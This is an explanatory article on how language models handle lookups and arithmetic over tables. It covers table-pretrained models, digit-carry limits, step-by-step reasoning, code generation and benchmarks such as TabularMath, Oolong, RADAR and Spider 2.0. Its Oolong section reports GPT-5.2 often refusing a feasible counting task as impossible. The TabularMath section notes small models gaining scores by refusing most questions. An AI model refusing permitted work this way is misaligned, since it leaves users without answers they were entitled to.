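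The shuffling test is more revealing because shuffling a column changes the facts in the table without making it harder to read. In the sales table, the North's rows might end up with revenues of 70, 110 and 90, making the correct total 270. A model that works from the table's contents should do about as well as before, but OmniTab lost 13.4 points, TAPEX 11.8 and TAPAS 10.0.

Mouravieff and colleagues concluded that the earlier models had overfitted. For example, a model can learn to name the first row when asked who won, as in the medal table with China at the top, or it might rely on typical pairings of names and numbers. Neither shortcut works after the table is shuffled.

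The model that selects and leaves the computing to a tool lost only 5.0 points. A version that chose only the columns and left everything else to the tool lost 1.4, though it started from a much lower 44.6%. The versions that did less of the computing themselves generally lost less.

### What replaced these models

Large general-purpose models have mostly replaced TAPAS, TAPEX and OmniTab. The survey *Large Language Models(LLMs) on Tabular Data* (2024) lists TAPAS among "earlier methods". But simply asking a general-purpose model wasn't enough at first. In Mouravieff and colleagues' comparison of published results on WikiTableQuestions, plain ChatGPT scored 43.3%, compared with 61.8% for OmniTab.

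The large models took the lead once they had more structure to work with. Binder, which has a language model write a program, reached 64.6%, and Chain-of-Table, in which the model transforms the table one step at a time, reached 67.3%. Some of that lead could come from benchmark questions in the large models' training data, a problem Mouravieff and colleagues mention. But the trend was clear, and a whole programming language replaced a fixed set of operations.

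Liu and colleagues tested TAPEX on writing SQL queries instead of answers and found no significant advantage over BART. They suggested that a model can learn to match the word "total" with `SUM` without knowing how to add. They also noted that their artificial queries don't teach grounding, which means matching the words of a question to the right columns and values.

### An exception in Kinyarwanda

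Researchers still build table-pretrained models for languages with little training data, such as Kinyarwanda, which has over 12 million speakers. *TabuLM* adds TAPAS-style row and column vectors to an existing Kinyarwanda text model, trains it on 172 government tables, and compares the result with GPT-4o, a general model from 2024.

The small model correctly named the highest or lowest value on 19 of 24 questions, compared with 7 of 27 for GPT-4o. On lookups, the small model got 4 of 14 right, while GPT-4o got 83%. Overall they were nearly level, with the small model getting 62% of 50 questions right and GPT-4o 64% of 86. The question sets differ partly because the small model skipped questions whose answer fell beyond its 512-token limit, which may have excluded some of the longer tables.

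Table pre-training probably doesn't explain the good result on maxima and minima. Three other models that had not pre-trained on tables did slightly better, at 81% to 89%. All four models were fine-tuned on about 420 questions from the same templates as the test, which taught them to answer by selecting a cell. Removing either of the new pre-training objectives raised the overall score by two points, or one question.

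GPT-4o scored low partly because it gave the wrong kind of answer. When asked which district had the largest population, it tended to reply with a population figure, although the prompt asked for the district's name. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered its score to 2 out of 27.

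## Sums, counts and chained steps without code

When a general-purpose model answers directly, it has to do the arithmetic itself after finding the cells. To give the North's total revenue, it has to find all three of the North's revenue cells and no others, add 120, 80 and 150 digit by digit, and keep track of the running total.

A sum or count requires finding every relevant cell, while a lookup requires finding only one. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for large collections of documents, where question-answering systems usually fetch a fixed number of relevant passages and pass them to a language model. That works when one good passage contains the answer. But if 40 passages mention something to count and the system fetches ten, the count comes out too low. A model with the whole table in its prompt doesn't have this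 limit, but it can still skip rows, and when all the values are positive, every skipped row makes the total too low.

Adding is also awkward because people carry digits from right to left on paper, while many models write numbers from left to right, one digit at a time. For the North, the units come to 0 and the tens to 2 + 8 + 5 = 15, so a person writes 5 and carries 1. The hundreds come to 1 + 0 + 1, plus the carried 1, which makes 3. These models have to write the 3 before they have written anything about the tens. A model that missed the carry would answer 250.

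### Adding inside the network

Attention can bring the numbers together, but another part of the network has to combine them. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared how models of different ability handle sums like 143 + 81. In models that were good at arithmetic, attention moved information between tokens and the MLPs combined it. Models that were weak at arithmetic lacked this division of work.

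*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other found only the last digit, using something like a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

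When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They had found a different process inside the network, so a model's explanation of a sum is poor evidence of how it did the sum.

The same last-digit component was active in many other kinds of text, including a table of monthly revenue and costs, where it helped predict the next cost. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so models may also add in other ways.

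*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar patchwork at the level of single neurons. Many neurons each follow a simple rule, and together they make the right answer more likely. One of these neurons mainly raises the probability of answers such as 5, 05 and 005.

Methods like these become less accurate as the list of numbers grows. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) gave three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sums of between 2 and 11 three-digit numbers, 5,000 for each length. Accuracy fell steeply as the sums got longer. They attribute the drop to the models looking no further than the next column to the right when writing each digit.

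In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9. Whether the tens produce a carry depends on the units, 7 + 5 = 12, which this method ignores, so the model has to guess whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4. With two numbers, this happens only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9.

Adding more numbers creates more of these cases. With four numbers, the units can carry as much as 3, so the hundreds digit is uncertain whenever the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, so the hundreds digit could be 8 or 9. If the digits are random, the hundreds digit is uncertain in 10% of sums of two numbers, 30% of sums of four and 90% of sums of ten. If half the guesses in those cases were right, the hundreds digit would be correct in 95%, 85% and 55% of all sums.

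For two numbers, that is close to what the models did. With no worked example in the prompt, Gemma-7B got the hundreds digit right 97.1% of the time and Mistral-7B 94.6%. Baeumel and colleagues predicted 97.4% by assuming that the tens digits were equally likely to add up to any total from 0 to 18, although 9 is the most common.

They also trained simple classifiers to read upcoming digits from the models' internal vectors. While Gemma and Mistral were writing the hundreds digit, the classifiers recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits as a single token, so it has to work them out together, and the classifiers recovered all three from its vectors. Even so, Baeumel and colleagues concluded that Llama relies on the same one-digit lookahead.

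*The Shape of Addition* (2026) also traces wrong digits to carries. If a digit is one too low, the model missed a carry, and if it is one too high, the model added a carry that wasn't there. This inference assumes that models usually add the digits within a column correctly.

A model can also use an intermediate result without writing it down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed (4 + 5) * 3 with 27, Lindsey and colleagues found that the components for 4 + 5 pushed the model toward writing "9". Because the prompt also contained a multiplication, the same components also passed the 9 to the next step. This calculation has one intermediate value, while the manager's question about revenue per unit has fourteen.

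### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out its work avoids some of these problems. Each line, such as 120 + 80 = 200, adds only two numbers, and the running total becomes part of the text, where the model can use attention to retrieve it like any other number.

TableBench, a benchmark with many tables from financial reports and competitions, can show how much this helps because it scores fact checking, which is closer to lookup, separately from numerical reasoning. Its tables are small, averaging about 17 rows and 7 columns, but its questions take 6.26 steps on average.

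*Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (Maurya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on TableBench, each with at most 8 billion parameters. The table compares results from a plain request for the answer with results from a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The TableLLM models had extra training on TableBench's own training questions.

| Model | Fact checking, plain | Fact checking, with steps | Numerical, plain | Numerical, with steps |
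|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 41.7% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 56.3% | 9.8% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.2% | 74.0% | 13.4% | 37.0% |
| TableLLM-Qwen2-7B | 62.5% | 67.7% | 14.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 78.1% | 55.9% | 54.2% |

Asking for written steps raised the numerical scores of the five TableLLM models by 17 points on average and their fact-checking scores by less than one point. This would fit if written steps mainly make up for weak arithmetic. However, the coding model gained about as much on fact checking as on numerical questions. Qwen3-8B gained nothing, probably because Qwen3 models tend to reason at length without being asked.

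Qwen3-8B is much better at calculating than older models of its size, but with the best prompt that Maurya and colleagues tried, it still scored 64.5% on numerical reasoning, compared with 85.4% on fact checking.

### How small errors add up

A long calculation has many written steps, and each has to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes in different steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ.

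Reading a cell counts as one step, and so does each arithmetic operation. The North's total takes five steps (three cells and two additions), and the manager's question takes 28 (14 cells and 14 operations). The last row covers only the additions for the North in the version of the table with seven thousand rows.

| Steps | 98% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the North's total) | 90% | 95% | over 99% |
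| 12 | 78% | 89% | 99% |
| 24 | 62% | 79% | 98% |
| 28 (the manager's question) | 57% | 75% | 97% |
| 2,999 (additions in the large table) | almost 0% | almost 0% | 5% |

To have an even chance of getting through 2,999 additions, a model could make only about one mistake in 4,300.

Real errors aren't independent, though. If a model mistakes the Units column for Revenue, every cell it reads is wrong. If all of a model's mistakes fell on the same few questions, so that it got either all 24 steps right or all 24 wrong, 98% accuracy per step would give 98% correct answers instead of 62%. At the other extreme, if no question had more than one mistake, 48% of questions would contain one and only 52% of answers would be right. So a model that gets 98% of steps right could get anywhere from 52% to 98% of 24-step calculations right.

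Models also check their work. If a model catches and fixes half of its mistakes, and never changes a right step to a wrong one, its accuracy per step rises from 98% to 99%, and its chance of getting all 24 steps right rises from 62% to 79%. Some mistakes also don't affect the answer. A model looking for the highest revenue can misread most of the low ones and still get the right answer.

The formula therefore underestimates accuracy when mistakes cluster in a few questions, when the model corrects them, or when they don't affect the final answer. It overestimates accuracy when mistakes are spread thinly over many questions, as in the 52% case, or when steps get harder as the table or calculation grows.

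### Lookup and calculation in MMTU

MMTU contains 28,136 questions over 61,763 tables, and GPT-5 scored 69.6% on it overall. Xing and colleagues drew its 25 tasks from decades of research on databases, programming languages and web data. Two of the tasks are plain lookups, in which a model returns a value planted in a large table or finds its position. GPT-5 scored 92.0% and 94.1% on these. On questions about a table, it scored 82.7% with tables from Wikipedia and 49.7% on FinQA, whose questions require arithmetic over financial reports.

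It scored only 17.0% at predicting spreadsheet formulas, and DeepSeek-R1 did no better, at 13.4%.

These tasks differ in question length as well as in the kind of work. The results below are for GPT-5-Chat, a version of GPT-5 for ordinary conversation. The length given for each task is the median question length in tokens.

| Task | What the model returns | Median length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
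| Find a planted value | A cell or its position | about 22,500 | 55–57% |
| Check a statement against a table | True or false | 584 | 85.2% |
| Answer a question about a table | An answer | 537 | 46.0% |
| Work out how one table became another | Code | 297 | 63.0% |
| Put a table into database form | Code | 1,692 | 50.0% |
| Produce a table from a description of its layout | Code | 1,828 | 24.2% |
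| Predict a spreadsheet formula | A formula | 1,315 | 8.1% |

GPT-5-Chat did worse at finding a value in a huge table than at writing code to turn one tiny table into another, so table size can evidently matter more than whether the task is a lookup.

The formula task tests whether a model can guess from the surrounding cells, with no written request, which formula a person meant to enter. The spreadsheet would do the calculating, so the low score doesn't measure arithmetic either. Similarly, the transformation tasks test whether a model can choose the right operations and write them as code.

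Xing and colleagues divided the questions in each task into four groups by table length and combined the results across tasks. Accuracy fell from the shortest group to the longest for all four models they examined in detail, including GPT-5.

Wide tables were particularly hard. GPT-4o, which could almost always find a fact planted in ordinary long text, found a planted cell 81% of the time in tables with 50 rows and 5 columns, but only 43% of the time in tables with 5 rows and 50 columns. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reading vertically, which models trained on running text have rarely done. Summing a column also requires reading vertically. Shuffling the columns hurt the models more than shuffling the rows, even though the three leftmost columns, which usually identify the row, stayed in place.

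They then read ten wrong answers from each task. Misunderstanding the table accounted for 38% of the errors, and faulty reasoning or code for 28%. In one case, a model chose the right operation, splitting a list of baseball seasons into separate rows, but gave the position of the Season(s) column as fifth instead of sixth.

### The same arithmetic in bigger tables

MMTU's tasks differ in many ways, so its results can't separate the difficulty of calculating from the difficulty of finding the numbers. *TabularMath* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) kept the calculation the same and changed the table around it.

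The researchers started with GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. A language model turned each problem into variables and equations and moved the numbers into a table, and a formal solver checked that the result was still consistent. They then added rows and columns of irrelevant data, which gave them the same 797 problems at three table sizes, averaging 41, 82 and 162 cells.

In one problem, a dance teacher named Judy gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who each pay $15, so she makes (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425 a week. The table also has rows for other teachers and extra columns for heart rate and body weight.

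| Model | Word problem | 41 cells | 82 cells | 162 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4 | 94.5% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.5% | 77.9% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9% | 53.9% | 34.5% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 95.5% | 53.7% | 30.4% | 14.6% |

Qwen-Math-7B, a model trained specially in mathematics, did as well as DeepSeek-V3 on the word problems but much worse than Qwen3-14B on the tables. It could do the arithmetic when the numbers were in the question. The larger tables only added irrelevant data, so the losses must come largely from finding the numbers. Tian and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers and found that the most common error was using the wrong cell. Arithmetic errors, such as one small model calculating 5 × 5 as 22.5, were less common.

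When asked directly for single values, such as how many eggs Janet's ducks lay per day, without the rest of the problem, the models did about 20 points better than on the full problems. So models that can find a cell when asked for it don't always find the same cell in the middle of a calculation, when they first have to work out which value they need.

If you estimate p in the formula above by measuring how often a model finds a cell when asked for one cell at a time, your estimate will be too high for a multi-step calculation.

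Tian and colleagues also made 1,000 problems that had no valid answer because the table was missing a value or contained two values that contradicted each other. They warned the models that something might be missing and counted how often they declined to answer. DeepSeek-V3 declined 82.8% of the problems with missing values and 68.0% of the contradictory ones. GPT-4 declined 80.2% of the problems with missing values but only 21.1% of the contradictory ones. Some small models scored well just by refusing most questions. The warning also lowered accuracy on ordinary problems for every type of model.

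### Counting over long text

A spreadsheet export can be far longer than 162 cells. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests aggregation at much greater lengths by filling prompts with short texts that are easy to classify, such as positive and negative reviews, each with a date and a user ID. The questions ask how many texts have a certain label, which label a group of users gets most, or how the mix of labels changed after a certain date. To answer them, a model has to label every text and then count.

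The scoring is lenient. A numerical answer off by one still earns 75% of the credit, and one off by five earns 24%. Even so, scores fell as the prompts got longer, and most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead of the other models on shorter prompts but about level with Claude Sonnet at 256,000 tokens.

To check whether these models had simply mislabeled more texts as the prompts got longer, Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label next to each text. This made the prompt a long table with columns for date, user, text and label, and turned most of the questions into counts with a condition. Four models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains weren't consistently larger for longer prompts. The models mainly struggled to pick out the relevant entries and count them.

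In many of the failures, the model never gave an answer. With prompts of 256,000 tokens, a quarter of what it can accept, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before it finished reasoning on 64% of questions. Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. DeepSeek-R1 tended to label every text before deciding which ones were relevant, and 56% of its attempts contained no answer.

GPT-5.2 often refused the task as impossible or impractical. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, which is about 17% of all the questions. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of all the questions.

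Bertsch and colleagues also collected questions about transcripts of a show in which people play *Dungeons & Dragons*, a role-playing game. Fans of the show had already counted the answers by hand, such as how many times the players cast a certain type of spell. A GPT-5 system that searched the transcripts for relevant lines scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 reading the full transcripts. This is the problem Zhu and colleagues described, in which a search that returns only the best matches tends to miss some of the things to count.

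### Architecture, training and room to reason

By 2026, the gap between lookup and calculation without code had narrowed a great deal on small tables. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% on fact checking and 8% on numerical reasoning, while the later Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, scored 79% and 56%. The gap was still wide on long inputs. On the private-equity spreadsheets in FinSheet-Bench, the three best models got 94% of lookups right but only a third of medians. Newer models may do better.

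One explanation for the remaining difficulty is the architecture of language models. Like TAPEX, they have the same number of layers however long the table is, so a total over thousands of rows, written without intermediate steps, will in practice be an estimate. They also write digits from left to right, so they must choose the first digit before writing any of the digits that determine the carry into it. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are "inherently limited" in adding many numbers.

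There is good evidence that this is not a limit on all such networks. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network of the same general type learned to represent the carry explicitly when trained to multiply four-digit numbers with separators between the parts of the text. The paper argues that large models don't learn this because their training data "never forced" them to. If rough estimates and memorized last digits are good enough for most of the sums in a model's training text, training does little to push it toward a better method.

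Tian and colleagues also improved two small models by training them on about 6,000 extra examples made with the same method. On the largest tables, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 20.6% to 36.4% and Qwen2.5-3B from 15.7% to 36.5%, with no change to the architecture. Gains on other benchmarks averaged only about 4 points, so some of the improvement came from practice on this type of problem.

More reasoning also helps, but only up to a point. In FinSheet-Bench, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.2's score by more than 20 points. On Oolong, a higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5-nano with short prompts but made almost no difference beyond 64,000 tokens. When Gemini 3 Pro reasoned longer about prompts of the same length, it was less likely to be right, perhaps because harder questions take more reasoning. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that models would do better if they could budget their reasoning, for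 example by double-checking less often when they are running out of space.

The evidence is consistent with the architecture limiting answers that a model writes down at once, and with training and space limiting answers that it works out step by step. Better training can make each step more reliable and reduce wasted steps, but a total still needs a step for every row it adds. At around 15 tokens per addition, the North's total in the seven-thousand-row table would take about 45,000 tokens, before any checking.

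## Letting the model write a program

When the model writes a program, it doesn't have to do the thousands of additions in a large table itself. Most of the difficulty is then in choosing what the program should add.

### From question to answer

Suppose the manager asks an agent how revenue per unit changed from Q1 to Q2 in each region. The model starts with grounding, which is easy here because Revenue, Units, Region and Quarter are all columns in the sales table. It can be harder in a company database, which might have separate columns for gross and net revenue or store the quarters as codes.

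Next, the model needs a plan, such as adding up revenue and units for each region and quarter, dividing one total by the other, and comparing the two quarters. It then writes the first part as code:

`SELECT Region, Quarter, 1.0 * SUM(Revenue) / SUM(Units) FROM sales GROUP BY Region, Quarter`

The database runs this query and returns one value for each region and quarter. The model reads these values and can write a second query to calculate the percentage changes, ideally from the stored values rather than the rounded ones on the screen.

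The model can revise its query when something goes wrong. If the query had used a column called Price, the database would have returned an error because no such column exists, and the model could have looked up the real names and tried again. The model may also revise the query after an odd result, such as two rows instead of the expected four.

Some systems turn these steps into separate stages. In *SheetBrain*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) built one for spreadsheets. In their system, GPT-4.1 first reads a preview of up to 10,000 tokens and summarizes the layout. It then writes and runs Python over several rounds. Finally, it goes through a checklist, and if the answer fails, it starts another round with comments on what to fix.

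SheetBrain keeps the sheet in a variable that the code can refer to, so the model's prompt doesn't have to include thousands of cells. When the researchers replaced the code with conventional tool calls, accuracy on a small set of hard spreadsheet questions fell from 79.1% to 65.1%.

When the model writes a program, the computer does the arithmetic correctly, apart from tiny rounding differences in decimals, and uses every row that meets the query's conditions. This is the part of the work that grows with the table. The model can still choose the wrong columns, filters, level of detail or formula.

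The manager's question requires about six such choices: two columns to add up, two to group by, the formula, and which quarter to compare with which. If a model got each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all six right 89% of the time. Answering without code takes 28 steps, and at the same accuracy per step the model would get them all right 57% of the time.

### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

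A *silent error* is a wrong result from a program that runs without an error message. The manager's question offers several chances to make one. A model might reasonably calculate the revenue per unit of each row and then take the average:

`SELECT Region, Quarter, AVG(1.0 * Revenue / Units) FROM sales GROUP BY Region, Quarter`

In the South, revenue per unit in Q1 was 9 for tea and 15 for coffee, which average to 12. In Q2 it was 11 and 14, which average to 12.5. The query therefore gives a rise of 4.2%, while dividing total revenue by total units gives a rise of 12%. For the North, the query gives a fall of 10.7% instead of a fall of 6.25%.

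The database did the arithmetic correctly both times. The first query counts tea and coffee equally, although the South sold 10 units of tea and only 4 of coffee in Q1. Tea's price rose by 22% and coffee's fell by 7%, so giving coffee too much weight hides most of the rise. The first query would suit a question about how the price of a typical product changed. Someone checking the code has to know which question the manager meant.

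A smaller mistake can do as much damage. In databases such as PostgreSQL and SQLite, dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder. Without the `1.0 *` in the correct query, 150 divided by 14 becomes 10, and the South's rise comes out at 20%.

Joins, which combine tables by matching a shared column, cause another kind of silent error. Suppose the manager wants the name of each region's sales contact next to its total, and a second table called contacts lists one person for the North and two for the South. The model writes:

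`SELECT sales.Region, SUM(Revenue) FROM sales JOIN contacts ON sales.Region = contacts.Region GROUP BY sales.Region`

Each of the South's four rows matches two contacts, so each row appears twice in the joined table. The South's total comes out at 660 instead of 330, while the North's stays at 350, so the South wrongly appears to be the bigger region. Checking revenue per unit wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the join also doubles the South's units and the ratio stays the same.

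Joins can also lose rows. If the contacts table had no entry for the North, this query would leave the North out. The guarantee that the computer uses every row covers only the rows left after the model's joins and filters.

Pándy, Lakatos and Hajdu (2025), in *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning*, sorted the errors in generated Python into six types. Syntax and runtime errors stop the program. The program can still finish with any of the other four, which are wrong values, wrong calculations with the right values, wrong scale and wrong sign.

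They tested Qwen3 4B, a small model, on 497 arithmetic questions from TAT-QA, the benchmark of financial reports on which TAPEX did badly. The model got 199 wrong. The largest group of similar errors was 34 answers to percentage-change questions that had the wrong scale and didn't indicate that the number was a percentage.

Adding one prompt rule, that a percentage change has the scale "percent", raised overall accuracy from 60.0% to 64.6%. Further rules raised it to 70.8%. The researchers wrote the rules after studying errors on the same questions used for scoring, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

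### From Codex to Spider 2.0

Researchers began testing general-purpose models on this kind of work with Codex, which OpenAI trained on public code and released in 2021. One test was text-to-SQL, in which a model turns an English question into a database query. *Program-of-thought prompting*, from 2022, applied the idea to reasoning in general by having the model write its reasoning as a program and an interpreter do the calculating. DS-1000, a benchmark that followed soon after, tested models on standalone data-science problems in Python.

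Code alone didn't solve the problem for models of that generation. On the TAT-QA questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 29.4% right when answering directly and 36.4% when it wrote Python. Pándy and colleagues rewrote each table as a list of values, each labeled with its row and column headers. With both code and the new layout, the model got 52.6% right. With the new layout but no code, its accuracy fell from 29.4% to 21.3%. The labels made it easier for a program to pick out the right values, but didn't help the model calculate.

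Text-to-SQL scores rose quickly on early benchmarks. *Spider 2.0* reports that by late 2024 a code agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 91.2% of Spider 1.0, the standard test, and 73.0% of the harder BIRD, but only 21.3% of the paper's new benchmark. On the benchmark's website, XLANG Lab reports that GPT-4o scored 86.6% on Spider 1.0 and 10.1% on Spider 2.0.

The new tasks come from companies' real workflows. A database can have more than 3,000 columns, the correct query often exceeds 100 lines, and the tasks use several dialects of SQL. Choosing the right columns becomes much of the work when there are 3,000 of them, rather than the five in the sales table.

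Scores on Spider 2.0 have risen a lot since then. Tunguz's *spider 2 benchmark trends*, an undated post by an investor that cites GPT-5, gives a peak of 59% on the version that uses Snowflake databases. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a 2026 ranking on a different version of the benchmark, lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 50.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 46.7%. Interfaze sells AI models and ranks its own product first, at 52.9%. Stronger models may score higher.

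It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the models. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked the reference answers and found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD questions they audited and 62.8% of those from the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0. Correcting BIRD changed agents' scores by between −7% and +31% and moved some agents up to nine places in the ranking. These benchmarks measure *execution accuracy*, the share of queries whose result equals the reference result, so a correct query counts as a failure if the reference is wrong.

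### Large tables and faulty data

Code helps most on questions that need arithmetic over long tables, where models without code struggle most. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with 53 questions that data scientists wrote about real tables, such as what the average fare per mile was in a list of taxi rides. Each model answered once directly and once as an agent with a Python tool, with the whole table in the prompt both times.

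When models answered directly, accuracy fell as the tables grew and was close to zero at 16,000 tokens. With code, it stayed about the same from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Models answering directly did better on wide tables than on narrow ones of the same length, probably because they calculated row by row and the wide tables had fewer rows. Xing and colleagues, by contrast, had found that wide tables made it particularly hard to find a single cell.

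The researchers also planted faults in up to a tenth of the rows to make a straightforward calculation go wrong. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for three of the nine models, on input tables of about 8,000 tokens.

| Data | GPT-4.1, direct | GPT-4.1, code | o4-mini, direct | o4-mini, code | Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.0% | 98.1% | 83.0% | 100% | 71.7% | 84.9% |
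| Missing values | 13.2% | 37.7% | 49.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 73.6% |
| Placeholders such as −1 or 9999 | 11.3% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 56.6% | 54.7% |
| Implausible extremes | 6.2% | 60.4% | 56.2% | 83.3% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Mixed formats | 28.3% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% | 56.6% | 73.6% |
| Contradictions | 12.5% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 41.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |

On clean tables, code helped all nine models and nearly closed the gap between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length. This suggests that the weaker models could already identify the right calculation and mainly lacked a way to carry it out. On faulty tables, code still helped most of the time, and the small losses on placeholders amounted to one or two questions.

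The hardest faults were contradictions, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts or a runner whose rank doesn't fit their finishing time. With code, the best of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1, got 48.2% of these questions right. A contradictory row doesn't make a program fail, so to notice the problem, the model has to think of comparing two columns that the question may not mention. The prompt warned the models about all five types of fault, so they might do worse in ordinary use, without a warning.

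Models with code also tended to apply standard cleaning routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without finding out what was wrong. On questions where dropping the row was the right fix, code raised o4-mini's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.6%. When the model instead had to work out the correct value from the rest of the table, such as a body mass index from a person's height and weight, its accuracy was 47.6% without code and 44.8% with it.

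### When writing code makes things worse

Every RADAR table is a clean grid with one header row, which pandas can load in one line. Tables in scientific papers are often much messier. *SciTaRC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 371 questions about such tables, mostly from AI papers. Models receive the tables as raw LaTeX, the code that typesets them. In one table, most cells contain two scores separated by a slash, such as 17.7 / 40.5, and several blocks of rows repeat the same model names.

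One question about that table is which language is hardest for a certain speech model, and for which other speech models a different language is hardest. To answer it, a language model has to take the second score from each cell, average the scores for each language across the blocks, find the lowest average, and repeat this for every other speech model.

The best models, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, got 76.8% of the questions right when reasoning in prose. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 69.3% right in prose but only 36.1% when it had to write a program. Questions with a lot of calculation lowered accuracy more with code than with prose, though code might be expected to help with them.

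The model wrote one program and could not see the result and revise it, so the code had to work the first time. SheetBrain, which looks at the layout before writing code, did improve results on messy tables. It scored 78.3% on RealHiTBench, which has merged headers and nested tables, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4.1 alone. The gain was 10.5 points on fact checking and 3.2 on numerical questions, so most of the benefit probably came from reading the tables more carefully.

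Code can also make lookups harder, since the model has to describe the cell it wants precisely enough for a database to find it. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAgentBench*, tested this with 22,573 questions about 100 people's records of sleep, diet, activity and mood. Some ask for a single fact from a certain time, and others for a statistic over a longer period. The models either received a person's records in the prompt or wrote one SQL query to a database and then answered from the result. These are GPT-4o's scores:

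| Type of question | Records in the prompt | One database query | One database query, when it returned all the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 69.8% | 42.5% | 93.7% |
| Aggregated statistic | 15.6% | 26.5% | 98.9% |

Querying the database helped with statistics and hurt with single facts, but the first two columns aren't fully comparable because the scores for records in the prompt seem to cover only questions about one person. GPT-4o's overall score in that setting, 57.0%, lies within the range of its scores on those questions, which would be impossible if the 9,121 questions about several people had counted as failures. The two settings are closer on the simplest questions about one person, at 62.6% and 55.7%.

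When the records were in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers were also limited to 32 tokens, which isn't enough to write out a sum over a month of sleep records. The 15.6% is therefore its score without writing out the steps, and a model with space to reason would probably do better.

The last column also needs care because it covers only the questions for which the query ran. About 64% of GPT-4o's queries ran, and 36% of those returned everything needed for the answer, which comes to 23% of all questions. Tian and colleagues report this 36% as EX, an abbreviation that other text-to-SQL work uses for execution accuracy over all questions. Their EX leaves out queries that failed to run and accepts results with extra data.

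When a query returned everything, GPT-4o answered correctly 95.7% of the time, so those questions account for about 22 points of its overall score of 34.7%. The other 13 points came from questions where the query had failed or returned too little. Some of those answers may have been lucky, since the scoring allows small numbers to be off by one.

The pattern still fits RADAR's finding that models rarely go wrong once they have the right data and a tool to calculate with. Even with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose queries ran 89% of the time, only 56% of the queries that ran returned complete data.

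### One program or several

*TReB* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for a model to answer the same kinds of question. In the first, the model reasons in prose with the table in its prompt. In the second, it writes a single program, and the program's output is the answer. In the third, it works as an agent that plans, writes code, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. The table isn't in the prompt in the two code modes, so the model has to load and inspect it with code.

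A separate model judged the answers. The table has average scores out of 100 for three open models on questions that need a calculation and on longer analyses with at least three steps.

| Model | Calculation: prose | Calculation: one program | Calculation: loop | Long analysis: prose | Long analysis: one program | Long analysis: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 42.1 | 46.5 | 61.3 |
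| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 45.1 | 54.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8 | 77.7 | 61.5 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 27.5 |

The first two models did best with the loop, and it helped them most on long analyses. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, calculated about equally well in all three modes. Llama did worse in the loop, so a loop helps only if the model can use it well. The best score on long analyses was still under 65, even though the researchers had left out tables with more than one header row.

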